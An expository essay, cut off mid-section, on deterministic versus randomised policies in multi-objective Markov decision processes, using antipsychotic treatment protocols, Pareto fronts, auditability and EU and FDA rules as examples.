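# Deterministic policies for interpretable decision protocols, and their cost when there are several objectives

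## Policies, objectives and the Pareto front

A treatment protocol is a written rule for what clinicians should do in each situation they are likely to meet. Mathematicians call such a rule a policy, and since the 1950s they have had a model for working out which policy is best, the Markov decision process. *INTEGRATE* (McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) condenses the drug treatment of schizophrenia into a one-page flowchart. A patient who expresses no preference starts on 5 mg of aripiprazole a day. The clinician assesses the response after a week and raises the dose in steps if the drug is not working. If hallucinations or delusions persist after at least four weeks at a therapeutic dose, the clinician and patient discuss changing the drug, and if a second drug also fails, they discuss a trial of clozapine. The flowchart also covers side effects. For example, a patient who gains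 5% or more in weight within three months may need metformin, a different antipsychotic or a GLP-1 drug. Relieving symptoms often conflicts with avoiding side effects, and *INTEGRATE* leaves the balance to the patient's preferences.

Hospital staff who have to read and check such a protocol will usually want a fixed rule, which always gives the same case the same treatment. But when there are two goals, a rule that sometimes chooses the drug at random can achieve average results that no fixed rule can. Since a fixed rule can run to thousands of lines and a one-page rule can include a random choice, keeping the protocol short enough to read is a separate requirement with its own trade-off.

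### The model and its policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it by six parts:

- a finite set of states $S$, for example the combinations of symptom level and body weight that a patient can show at a visit;
- a finite set of actions $A$, for example the available drugs;
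- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that a patient in state $s$ who receives action $a$ will be in state $s'$ at the next visit;
- a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, the expected immediate gain from that step;
- a distribution $\mu$ over the states in which patients first arrive;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they lie.

The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two visits from now counts for 8.1. "Markov" refers to the assumption, built into $T$ and $R$, that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

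Choosing what to include in the state is difficult in medicine. *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) notes that an analyst can always satisfy the Markov assumption by including the patient's whole history. But there may then be too little data to learn from, and clinicians may want a policy they can easily interpret. In practice, analysts settle for a few summaries that predict nearly as well as the full history.

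A deterministic policy assigns exactly one action to each situation, such as giving olanzapine to every patient with severe symptoms and normal weight. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions and draws one at random, as in a randomised trial. In CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotics, most patients started on one of five drugs, each with the same probability.

Policies also differ in what information they use. A stationary policy uses only the current state, as in offering metformin whenever the patient's long-run blood sugar is in a given range. A memory-based policy may also use the past, as in trying clozapine once two other drugs have failed. If the state includes the number of failed drugs, the clozapine rule becomes stationary, so the label depends on how the analyst defined the state. Either kind of policy can be deterministic or stochastic. For example,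 the second phase of CATIE used a stochastic, memory-based rule. Patients whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms received clozapine with probability one half, and otherwise one of three other drugs.

### One objective: a fixed rule is enough

For an MDP with no fixed last step and a single reward that adds up over time, a classical theorem holds: some policy that is both deterministic and stationary is optimal. Roijers and colleagues point to Ronald Howard's 1960 treatment of it. The reasoning is short. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest value that any policy can obtain from state $s$. Taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards is worth

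$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')].$$

The value of choosing an action at random is the probability-weighted average of these $Q$ values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. If one drug has a value of 6 and another 4, choosing between them with a fair coin has a value of 5. The best obtainable value in each state is therefore that of the best single action, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$, which is the Bellman optimality equation. Choosing a maximising action in every state gives a deterministic policy that attains $V^*$ everywhere.

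Memory does not help either. Two patients in the same state face the same probabilities and rewards whatever their pasts, so an action that is best for one is best for the other. Choosing at random between two equally good drugs does no harm, but it is never necessary.

The guarantee that some optimal policy is deterministic requires that the clinician observe the full state and that the rewards be additive. It depends less on the horizon. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, plan for a fixed number of decisions, so the best action generally depends on how many remain. For example, a drug with slow benefits may be worth starting at the first visit but pointless at the last. The optimal policy then has to take into account the number of decisions left, but it can still be deterministic.

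### Several objectives: dominance, front and hull

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs from an MDP in one part only. Each step yields a list of rewards, one per objective, in place of a single number. The value of a policy $\pi$ becomes a value vector,

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \,\Big|\, \pi\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{r}_{k+1}$ is the list of rewards from one step. Lizotte and Laber used two rewards when they analysed data from CATIE's 1,460 patients. One was 100 minus the patient's percentile on a standard scale of psychotic symptoms at the end of the study, and the other was 100 minus the percentile for body mass index, so that higher is better on both.

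Value vectors can't always be ranked from worst to best as single numbers can, because one policy may do better than another on symptoms but worse on weight. They can still be compared by Pareto dominance, where one vector dominates another if it is at least as high in every objective and strictly higher in at least one. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors that no allowed policy dominates. A policy on the front can be improved in one objective only by worsening another.

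Lizotte and Laber give a small example for a final decision, where choosing an action is the same as choosing a policy. Each option has two scores, which can be read as symptom relief and freedom from side effects. A strong drug scores (9, 1), a mild drug (1, 9), and two moderate drugs (4.9, 4.9) and (4.6, 4.6). On a chart with symptom relief on the horizontal axis, the strong drug is at the lower right, the mild drug at the upper left, and the moderate drugs near the middle. The first moderate drug dominates the second because it scores higher on both objectives. The Pareto front consists of the other three drugs, since switching from any one of them to another improves one score but lowers the other.

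Choosing among them requires a scalarisation, a function that turns a value vector into one number. The most common is a weighted sum, with positive weights that add up to 1. Let $w$ be the weight on symptom relief. The strong drug then scores $9w + (1-w) = 1 + 8w$ and the mild drug $9 - 8w$. Both scores equal 5 at $w = 0.5$, and at any other weight one of them is above 5. The first moderate drug scores 4.9 whatever the weight, so no weighting selects it.

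| Treatment | Value vector | Weighted sum, $w=0.25$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.75$ | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong drug | (9, 1) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Mild drug | (1, 9) | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate drug | (4.9, 4.9) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Second moderate drug | (4.6, 4.6) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The convex hull consists of the policies that are best under some weighting, together with the mixtures between them. Here the term means only the upper-right edge of a set of points, although in geometry it covers the whole outline. A mixture policy draws one of several deterministic policies at the start and then follows it, so its value vector is an average of theirs. In the example, the hull is the straight line from the strong drug to the mild one. Its midpoint is (5, 5), and the first moderate drug lies just below it, on the front but not on the hull. That drug is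 on the front only if mixtures are not allowed. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, note that a front of deterministic policies may have concave regions like this one.

A different scalarisation can select a treatment in the dent. Suppose a patient judges each treatment by the lower of its two scores. The extremes then get 1 and the moderate drug gets 4.9, so the patient prefers the moderate drug. This function is monotonically increasing, meaning that more of any objective never lowers the result. Almost any sensible scalarisation has that property, so an analyst can rule out the second moderate drug, but not the first, without knowing anybody's preferences.

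Real drugs show the same pattern. Lizotte and colleagues found in the CATIE data that olanzapine was the best starting drug if only symptoms counted and ziprasidone if only weight did, while perphenazine and quetiapine were not best under any weighting of the two. Using a more detailed description of the patient, Lizotte and Laber found that weighted sums tended to eliminate the moderate drugs in favour of these two extremes. For a large part of the patient range only the extremes remained, and the average number remaining was 2.26 out of five. They call this "overly eager" and argue that a decision aid should show the moderate drug as well. That seems right for a drug at (4.9, 4.9). But being on the Pareto front is not in itself a strong reason to recommend a drug. If the two extremes were the only alternatives, a drug at (2, 2) would also be on the front, because each extreme scores only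 1 on one of the two objectives.

### Why not settle the weights first?

If the rewards are combined in a weighted sum with known weights, the MOMDP becomes an ordinary MDP with a deterministic stationary optimal policy, and none of this machinery is necessary. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton has proposed that a single summed reward can capture everything people mean by goals. Roijers and colleagues accept that one can argue for attaching weights in principle, but object that doing so in advance may be impossible, impractical or unwise.

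Sometimes the weights are unknown at planning time. Their example is a transport system that trades delay against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes from day to day. Replanning every day may be infeasible, but a set of policies that covers every possible price has to be computed only once. The same problem arises with clinical data. Lizotte and colleagues stress that when an analyst studies trial data, nobody yet knows how a future patient, the family and the doctor will weigh symptoms against side effects. The weights may also change during treatment, since a patient who has lived with a drug's side effects may come to mind them more. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) presents a method that uses a weighted sum, but estimates the weights from each patient's answers to questions and lets them change between stages of treatment.

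In other cases the weights are in dispute. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a committee whose members have different preferences and agendas, and committees commonly write protocols. The same person may also apply different weights on different occasions. The trainee psychiatrists surveyed in *Choice of antipsychotic treatment by European psychiatry trainees* mostly put efficacy first, but 34.5% rated side effects as most important when choosing for a patient, and 46.4% did so when choosing for themselves.

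People with settled preferences may still be unable to state them as numerical weights. Weighing hypothetical trade-offs is harder than choosing among real alternatives, so decision analysts usually present the options before asking for preferences. Lizotte and colleagues likewise start with the options and compute, for each drug, the range of weights that would make it the best choice. Among CATIE patients whose first drug had failed to control symptoms, clozapine came out best except for those who strongly wanted to limit weight gain. A doctor and patient can use that finding without naming a weight. They can also see when the patient's preferences are so close to the boundary between two drugs that they might as well choose by cost or dosing schedule.

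The usual alternative is trial and error, in which an engineer guesses a reward, looks at the resulting policy and adjusts the reward until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this "a semi-blind manual process" and object that it leaves the trade-off to engineers, who have no standing to decide it. They cite two studies on controlling a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. A single combined reward gave acceptable results in the first study, and trying several ways of combining the goals led to better policies in the second. Rewards for clinical reinforcement learning also remain hard to design because clinical outcomes have many dimensions, according to *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026).

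Known preferences can also cause problems if they are not a weighted sum. Suppose the patient who judges by the lower of two scores receives rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0) in two successive steps. The undiscounted total is (3, 3), which this patient rates at 3, but rating each step separately and adding the ratings gives 0. Because the scalarised rewards do not add up to the scalarised total, the Bellman equation does not apply, and the argument that a fixed rule is sufficient fails because it depends on that equation.

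Separate objectives also help an auditor check the reasons for a decision. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot smashed a vase. If the robot's model has a single score, the only answer is that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451 points. With separate objectives, the answer might be that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point. The auditor can then dispute either the estimated risk to the dog or the priority given to that risk.

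## Why clinicians and auditors want deterministic protocols

An auditor who reviews a treatment decision has to work out what the protocol prescribed for that patient and whether the clinician followed it. A deterministic protocol makes this easier because it prescribes exactly one action. Researchers who study planning with several objectives often mention benefits of this kind to explain why they exclude stochastic policies. Their reasons, usually given in a sentence or two, range from ease of reading and checking to fairness and safety. Several of these are reasons to want something other than a ban on randomness.

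### Where the preference comes from

Roijers and colleagues see no reason to exclude stochastic policies in most applications, but say these can be "clearly undesirable or even unethical" in some. Their example is treating a patient, where flipping a coin "may be inappropriate". They do not argue the point further. They cite two papers as examples of research on clinical treatment, including *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2010).

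The cited 2010 paper shows how to compute the best treatment for every possible weighting of two goals. It contains no objection to choosing treatments at random, and it doesn't address whether to allow this, because a deterministic policy is always enough when the goals are combined in a weighted sum. The method is also designed for data from trials that assigned treatments at random.

Lizotte and colleagues' longer 2012 paper doesn't argue against randomised policies either. It says that in medicine "we may additionally want the learned policy to be easily interpreted and implemented", but this remark is about which facts to include in a patient's description. When two treatments have nearly the same estimated value, the paper suggests recommending both and letting the physician or patient choose. It also criticises systems that ask for a patient's preferences and then recommend a single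 treatment, because they leave no room for the clinician's expertise.

Computer scientists who verify automated systems have given more practical reasons. In *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) write that randomisation limits reproducibility, "which complicates debugging", and that every copy of a product should have the same design. They say only that randomised strategies are "often despised" in medicine, citing another work. Röpke and colleagues write, without citing a source, that people often prefer deterministic policies for "safety, accountability, or interpretability". They do cite a source for their claim that stochastic policies may have catastrophic outcomes in safety-critical settings.

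All of these works assume that deterministic policies are preferable. Their results concern how to compute policies and provide little evidence about how clinicians or auditors cope with them. The reasons for preferring determinism may still be good, but each has to be judged on its own merits.

### Predicting and replaying a decision

Someone who can predict a protocol's action by hand can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. Suppose a protocol gives drug A to everyone with severe symptoms and normal weight. A pharmacist who receives an order for drug B for such a patient knows that it is either a mistake or a departure from the protocol that should have a reason. If the protocol instead gives A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, both orders are consistent with it. The pharmacist can understand this rule but can't use it to tell whether an order for either drug is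 a mistake.

An auditor reviewing past decisions has the same difficulty. One order for drug B is enough to show a departure from the deterministic rule, but to check the stochastic rule the auditor has to count orders. Among 100 such patients, about 30 should have received B, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 4.6$, so any count from 21 to 39 is within two standard deviations of the expected number. If the draw selected B for 30 patients and staff wrongly gave it to 8 more, the total of 38 would look normal.

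A similar problem arises in *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022), which trained a model to imitate physicians' real decisions on when to order a brain scan for people who might have Alzheimer's disease. The model estimates the probability that the physician will order a scan at each visit. In 8.4% of visits, it predicted a scan with 90% certainty but the physician ordered none. *POETREE* suggests that such visits may reveal flaws in care, and it is sensible to review them. But even if a 90% prediction is correct nine times out of ten, the physician in the remaining case may have done nothing wrong, and the model can't identify which visits involved a mistake.

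Better records solve much of this problem. If the clinic records the result of each random draw when it is made, the auditor can compare it with the treatment the patient received. A single mismatch then shows that the clinic departed from the protocol, just as it would if the protocol were deterministic. The need to replay decisions is therefore mainly a reason to avoid unrecorded draws. A later section explains how to make draws verifiable.

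Deterministic protocols need good records too. To replay a decision, an auditor must know which version of the protocol was in force and what information the clinician had at the time. If someone later corrected the patient's weight in the file, the replay may give a different answer. A memory-based policy also requires a reliable history of earlier treatments.

Delgrange and colleagues are right that randomisation complicates debugging. A fault that appears in one run out of fifty is much harder to find than one that appears every time. Programmers commonly deal with this by storing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its sequence of random draws. With the same seed and inputs, the program makes the same draws again. Debugging is therefore still possible, though it takes some discipline.

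No protocol can remove the uncertainty in how a patient responds to treatment. Two patients in the same state may receive the same drug, respond differently, and be on different drugs by the third visit. If each visit has two possible outcomes, a fixed rule still leads to eight possible courses over three visits. A deterministic protocol makes each decision repeatable given the patient's state at the time, but reproducing a whole course of treatment also requires a record of those states.

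### Equal treatment, coin flips and rare disasters

Another reason for determinism is that similar patients should receive similar care. Pace and colleagues observe that medical practice varies widely between regions and institutions without good reason. If every hospital followed the same deterministic protocol, this variation would be reduced. Under a shared stochastic protocol, patients in the same state would have the same probability of receiving each drug, but their treatments would still differ. A patient who received the less suitable drug could reasonably ask why, and the only explanation would be that it was chosen at random.

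Clinicians who follow a deterministic protocol can always give a reason for a decision, although the reason is sometimes weak. For a patient who weighed 80 kg, the 5% threshold for weight gain in the *INTEGRATE* flowchart is 4 kg. A patient who has gained 3.92 kg falls below it and one who has gained 4.08 kg falls above it, a difference of only 160 g. A fixed rule guarantees equal treatment only for patients it puts in the same category, so if staff applied the threshold mechanically, these two patients would get different care even if they were alike in every way that matters.

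The objection to choosing a treatment by coin flip is strongest when the patient needs a balance between the objectives. In the earlier example, a fair coin flip between the strong and mild drugs averages (5, 5), just above the moderate drug's (4.9, 4.9), but no patient experiences that average. Each patient gets either good symptom relief with bad side effects or poor relief with mild side effects. A patient who judges a treatment by the lower of its two scores would rate either result at 1 and the moderate drug at 4.9, and would be right to prefer the moderate drug.

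The average matters more to someone who is responsible for many patients. For example, a hospital manager may need to keep both the total number of relapses and the total cost of treatment within limits. A mixture of treatments can balance the two across the hospital even though no single patient's treatment does. The objection is then that individual patients are being used to meet a collective target, which is a serious but separate ethical question.

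A coin flip is also hard to defend when the patient has a clear preference. Someone who cares most about avoiding weight gain has a good reason to choose ziprasidone over olanzapine, and a random draw would ignore it. But if the available evidence gives no reason to prefer either drug, a draw does not worsen the patient's expected outcome. Patients who join randomised trials such as CATIE consent to draws of this kind. Roijers and colleagues therefore seem about right to say only that a coin flip "may be inappropriate".

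The remaining worry is that a stochastic policy will occasionally choose something terrible. This can easily happen with learned policies, because many of them give every action at least a small probability. Suppose a policy chooses a dangerous dose once in 1,000 decisions on average. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the probability that it does so at least once is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

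The policy's average results might still look good, particularly if the designers gave too little weight to the harm.

The obvious remedy is to set the probability of the dangerous dose to zero and draw only among acceptable ones, since safety depends mostly on which actions the policy can take. This requires a list of the unacceptable doses in each state, but a deterministic policy needs the same scrutiny. If it has learned the wrong dose for a state, every patient who reaches that state will receive it. Staff may notice a repeated error sooner than a rare one, but it may harm more patients before they do.

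### What five physicians preferred

A very small consultation provides some evidence on which kinds of policy physicians find easy to understand. Pace and colleagues asked five practising UK physicians of differing seniority to compare several ways of presenting the decision whether to order a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan at a visit. The data came from about 1,600 people in a long-running American study of Alzheimer's disease. At each visit, the models used the patient's dementia severity score and the result of any scan at the previous visit, including whether the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, was smaller than average.

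The authors gave each physician a short presentation and did not reveal which method was their own. The physicians then rated how well they could understand the decision-making process. There were four displays:

- **A static decision tree**, which looked only at the current visit.
- **The authors' own method, POETREE**, which uses a decision tree that changes from visit to visit depending on the patient's history. After an earlier scan has shown a small hippocampus, for example, the next tree may recommend another scan if the dementia score changes, even if the latest scan looks acceptable.
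- **A triangle**, in which a patient's position represented beliefs about the stage of the disease, and lines divided the regions where the model would or would not order a scan.
- **A neural network**, presented as a table. Each row gave the observations from one visit, eight unlabelled numbers that summarised the patient's history, and the resulting action.

The table below also shows how well each model predicted the physicians' real decisions, measured as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen visit with a scan above a randomly chosen visit without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

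| Display | Understanding, out of 10 | Prediction of real decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Static tree | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 |
| Triangle | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| Neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 |

The physicians said the flowchart form of the POETREE trees was closest to their own way of working, in which they rule out possible diagnoses, tests or treatments step by step. Some found the triangle misleading, because patients usually progress in a line from normal ageing through mild impairment to dementia. They also could not tell how a patient's test results determined a position in the triangle. The physicians liked how one POETREE tree led to the next, but found POETREE's summary of the patient's history hard to interpret, which may help explain why the static tree scored higher.

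The static tree was easy to understand but predicted physicians' actions barely better than guessing. Pace and colleagues call it "overly-simplistic". A readable policy can therefore misrepresent actual practice, and an auditor who relied on it could question normal decisions.

Five people are too few to support firm conclusions, and the paper says that more participants would make the results more reliable. One of the five also helped turn a published guideline into a tree for another part of the study. More importantly, the physicians rated their own understanding. The study did not test whether they could predict the recommendation for a new patient or find an error in the policy, as an auditor would need to.

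The consultation also did not compare deterministic with stochastic policies. Each leaf of a POETREE tree contains probabilities for the possible actions, although the model reports the most likely one as its overall decision. The neural network's table listed exactly one action for every visit but scored 0.3, so a definite action was not enough to make the policy understandable. To find out whether chance itself makes a protocol harder to use, researchers could show clinicians two versions of the same small tree, one with a single drug at each leaf and one with percentages, and compare how well the clinicians predict treatments and spot planted errors with each.

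### Deterministic does not mean readable

A neural network that always chooses its highest-scoring action is deterministic. The same input gives the same action every time, so its decisions are easy to replay. But a clinician who examines its thousands or millions of parameters will learn almost nothing about why it chose a particular action.

Even when each line of a policy table is clear, the table can be too long for a committee to review. In the experiments by Delgrange and colleagues, the number of possible deterministic stationary policies for a model often exceeded $10^{10{,}000}$. If every state offered two actions, a model with that many policies would have more than 33,000 states. With one line per state and 50 lines a page, the table for a single deterministic policy would fill more than 600 pages.

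A stochastic policy can be very short and easy to read. For example, "Give drug A with probability 0.7, otherwise drug B" is a complete rule for a given group of patients, and a reader can work out its average results from those of the two drugs. Its only failing is that the reader can't use it to predict which drug the next patient will receive.

Ruling out randomisation can make a policy harder to read. Delgrange and colleagues point out that memory can sometimes replace randomisation, but that an optimal policy without randomisation may need an arbitrarily large memory. Their definition of a "simple" strategy therefore limits memory separately. The physicians' difficulty with POETREE's summary of patient history suggests that this limit is sensible, since a deterministic rule may still confuse readers if it depends on a long history.

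Checking a policy by computer is different again from reading it. A model checker is a program that calculates whether a system meets a stated requirement, for example that the probability of a relapse within a year stays below 20%. Delgrange and colleagues built their method into one called Storm. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model in which only chance determines what happens next. The probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

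$$P^{\pi}(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,T(s,a,s'),$$

where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. For a deterministic policy, one action has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. For a stochastic policy, the checker averages over the actions. If 10% of patients relapse on drug A and 30% on drug B, a fair coin flip between them gives a relapse probability of exactly 20%. The computer can do this calculation for either kind of policy, and nobody has to be able to read the policy first.

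That makes model checking useful for policies that are too large to review by hand. But it checks only the properties that somebody specified, and its results depend on the accuracy of the model's transition probabilities. A clinician who reads a short protocol may notice a problem that nobody specified, such as a drug that the local pharmacy doesn't stock or a step that doesn't account for pregnancy. A hospital could reasonably want both checks, but only the clinician's review requires a small policy.

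Repeatability is harder still with language models that give clinical advice. Such a model writes its answer one piece at a time, usually drawing each piece at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question can produce different advice on different occasions. An operator can set the model to take the most probable piece every time, but small rounding differences in the computation can still change the choice between two almost equally probable pieces, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Two clinicians may also describe the same patient in different words and get different recommendations. A hospital that wants to audit such advice should store the question, the model's version and the full answer, because running the model again may not reproduce what the clinician saw.

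### What the law asks

American and European law both include provisions to help people review decisions, but neither requires determinism. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software when they treat a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this condition in January 2026. The guidance recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the evidence that it works.

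A short protocol with a stated probability could meet that condition, since a clinician can see the probability and the reason for it. A neural network that always gives the same answer for the same input but offers no usable explanation would be less likely to meet it. Software that fails the condition can still be legal, but the FDA may regulate it as a device, which usually brings more demanding requirements.

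The European Union's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. Such systems must automatically record events so that people can trace how they operated. They must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee them must be able to disregard or override that output. A stochastic system could meet all these requirements if it recorded its random draws and explained its probabilities.

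The EU AI Act's closest requirement to repeatability is that high-risk systems perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. This rule concerns how well a system performs, so a system could comply and still give two identical patients different recommendations. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would begin for medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

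## Which trade-offs are lost when randomisation is ruled out

In an MOMDP with finitely many states and actions, deterministic policies can reach the Pareto front. For any fixed positive weights, some deterministic stationary policy has the highest weighted sum of the objectives. That policy is on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. This is compatible with the warning researchers often give that, with several objectives, "a deterministic policy may not be optimal" (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*).

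Deterministic policies may leave gaps in the Pareto front that stochastic policies would fill. A person whose preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum of the objectives may want a trade-off that lies in one of these gaps.

### An example with one state

Roijers and colleagues adapt a small example from White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). It has one state and three actions, which can be read as three treatments that a clinician chooses among at every visit. Treatment A earns (3, 0), B earns (0, 3) and C earns (1, 1), where the first number is symptom relief and the second is freedom from side effects. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every visit adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Always giving A is therefore worth (30, 0), always giving B (0, 30) and always giving C (10, 10).

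None of these three policies dominates another. But suppose the clinic flips a fair coin for each new patient to decide whether that patient always gets A or always gets B. The value vector of this mixture policy is (15, 15), which dominates treatment C's (10, 10). If the coin selects A with probability $p$, the value vector is $(30p,\ 30(1-p))$, which dominates C's for any $p$ from one third to two thirds.

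Someone who maximises a weighted sum does not need the coin flip. It scores 15 at every weighting, and either A or B always scores at least as much. The coin flip is useful to someone who requires at least 15 on both objectives, because it meets that requirement exactly and none of the three fixed policies does.

One way to measure the loss across all possible requirements is to compare the area of achievable targets with and without randomisation. A target is a pair of minimum scores, one for each objective, and a policy meets it by reaching both. Always giving C meets every target in a square of area $10 \times 10 = 100$. The other two fixed policies add no area, because each scores 0 on one objective. With mixtures, the clinic can meet every target below the line from (30, 0) to (0, 30), a triangle of area $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 30 \times 30 = 450$. Ruling out randomisation therefore removes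 78% of the area. Researchers call this measure the hypervolume and often use it to compare algorithms.

The loss is often smaller than White's example suggests. In the earlier comparison of drugs, a coin flip between the strong and mild drugs averages (5, 5), while the moderate drug offers (4.9, 4.9). Someone who judges by the lower of the two averages loses only 0.1 by giving up the coin flip. The area still falls by about a third, from 49 to 32.2, because no single drug meets an uneven target such as (7, 3). The area is useful when nobody knows what future users will want, but it can greatly overstate what any one of them loses.

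### Why mixtures reach the hull and nothing lies beyond it

The pattern in White's example holds for every finite MOMDP with discounted rewards. Mixtures of deterministic stationary policies achieve every point in the convex hull of those policies' value vectors, and no policy of any kind achieves a point outside it.

Mixtures reach the hull because their value vectors are averages. If the clinic draws policy 1 with probability $p$ and policy 2 otherwise, the value vector is

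$$\mathbf{V} = p\,\mathbf{V}^{\pi_1} + (1-p)\,\mathbf{V}^{\pi_2}.$$

As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, this vector moves along the straight line between the two policies' vectors. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2009), in *Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks*, built policies this way and found that they matched users' preferences better than deterministic policies alone.

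A mixture is useful only if its policies are neighbours on the hull. Suppose a fourth treatment in White's example were worth (20, 20). A coin flip between A and B would average (15, 15), which the new treatment dominates. The useful mixtures would combine the new treatment with A or with B.

No policy's value vector lies outside the hull. If one did, a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) would separate it from the value vectors of all the deterministic stationary policies. The slope of that line corresponds to a weighting of the objectives under which the policy would score higher than every deterministic stationary policy. But for any fixed weights, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, which is a contradiction.

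We can check this directly in White's example. No treatment adds more than 3 to the sum of the two scores at a single visit, so the two scores of any policy add up to at most 30. They add up to 30 exactly on the line between always giving A and always giving B. The argument also covers memory-based policies. Once a protocol may use chance, memory cannot improve its averages.

Wakuta (1999), in *A note on the structure of value spaces*, reached the same points on the hull with policies that randomise between actions during the process, instead of drawing one policy at the start. These policies still depend only on the current state. In White's example, a clinic that flips the coin at every visit earns an average of (1.5, 1.5) each time. This adds up to (15, 15), the same average as with one flip per patient, although the patients' experiences are very different.

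A policy often needs little randomisation to reach a point on the hull. Assuming that the process can start in any state, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the value vectors of all stationary policies form a solid with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. For almost all transition probabilities and rewards, policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. With two objectives, a protocol can therefore usually reach any point between two neighbouring corners by randomising in that state and fixing the action everywhere else. Roijers and colleagues report a related result by Feinberg and Shwartz for problems with one objective to maximise and limits on several others. If any policy can meet the limits, then some policy meets them with no more random actions than there are limits.

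For other kinds of objectives, deterministic policies can fall short even with unlimited memory. In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour (2025) describe a commuter who can cycle to work or try to catch a train during a strike. The commuter wants a probability above 90% of arriving within 40 units of time, and an average journey of less than 27. No deterministic policy achieves both, even if it keeps track of how often the train has failed to leave. The commuter can achieve both by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, between trying the train until it leaves and trying it twice before cycling. Main and Randour prove that, for a very wide class of objectives, a mixture needs at most one more deterministic policy than there are objectives.

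### Six kinds of problem

Whether an analyst needs the whole Pareto front depends on three choices: whether to find one policy for known preferences or a set of policies to cover unknown ones, whether the scalarisation is a weighted sum or some other increasing function, and whether the protocol can use chance. Roijers and colleagues combine these choices into six cases rather than eight, because the availability of chance makes no difference for a weighted sum.

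| Preferences | Scalarisation | Chance | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Weighted sum | Either | One deterministic stationary policy |
| Unknown | Weighted sum | Either | A set of deterministic stationary policies with a best one for every weighting |
| Known | Other increasing function | Excluded | One deterministic policy, which may need memory |
| Known | Other increasing function | Available | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies |
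| Unknown | Other increasing function | Excluded | The Pareto front of deterministic policies, including those with memory |
| Unknown | Other increasing function | Available | The same set as for unknown weighted sums, with mixtures of its members |

Roijers and colleagues conclude that an analyst needs the Pareto front in only one of the six cases, when preferences are unknown and might not be a weighted sum of the objectives, and the policy must be deterministic. In the other five, a single policy or the corners of the convex hull are enough, though many researchers treat the front as the natural solution to any problem with several objectives. Even when the front is needed, the analyst can keep just one of any group of policies with identical value vectors.

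Ruling out randomisation can make planning harder as well as remove some trade-offs. In White's example, if the clinic may randomise, an analyst only has to compute two policies, always giving A and always giving B, because every other point on the front is a mixture of the two. If the clinic may not randomise, the analyst also has to consider treatment C and every deterministic policy that switches between treatments over time.

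The table assumes that people care about a policy's averages. That assumption is reasonable for some clinical decisions and wrong for others.

### Whose average is it?

Consider again the person who judges by the lower of two scores. Let $u(x,y) = \min(x,y)$, and let $\mathbf{G}$ be the pair of totals that one patient ends up with. $\mathbf{G}$ varies from patient to patient, and its average is the value vector. There are two ways to apply $u$:

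$$\text{utility of the average} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big), \qquad \text{average of the utility} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

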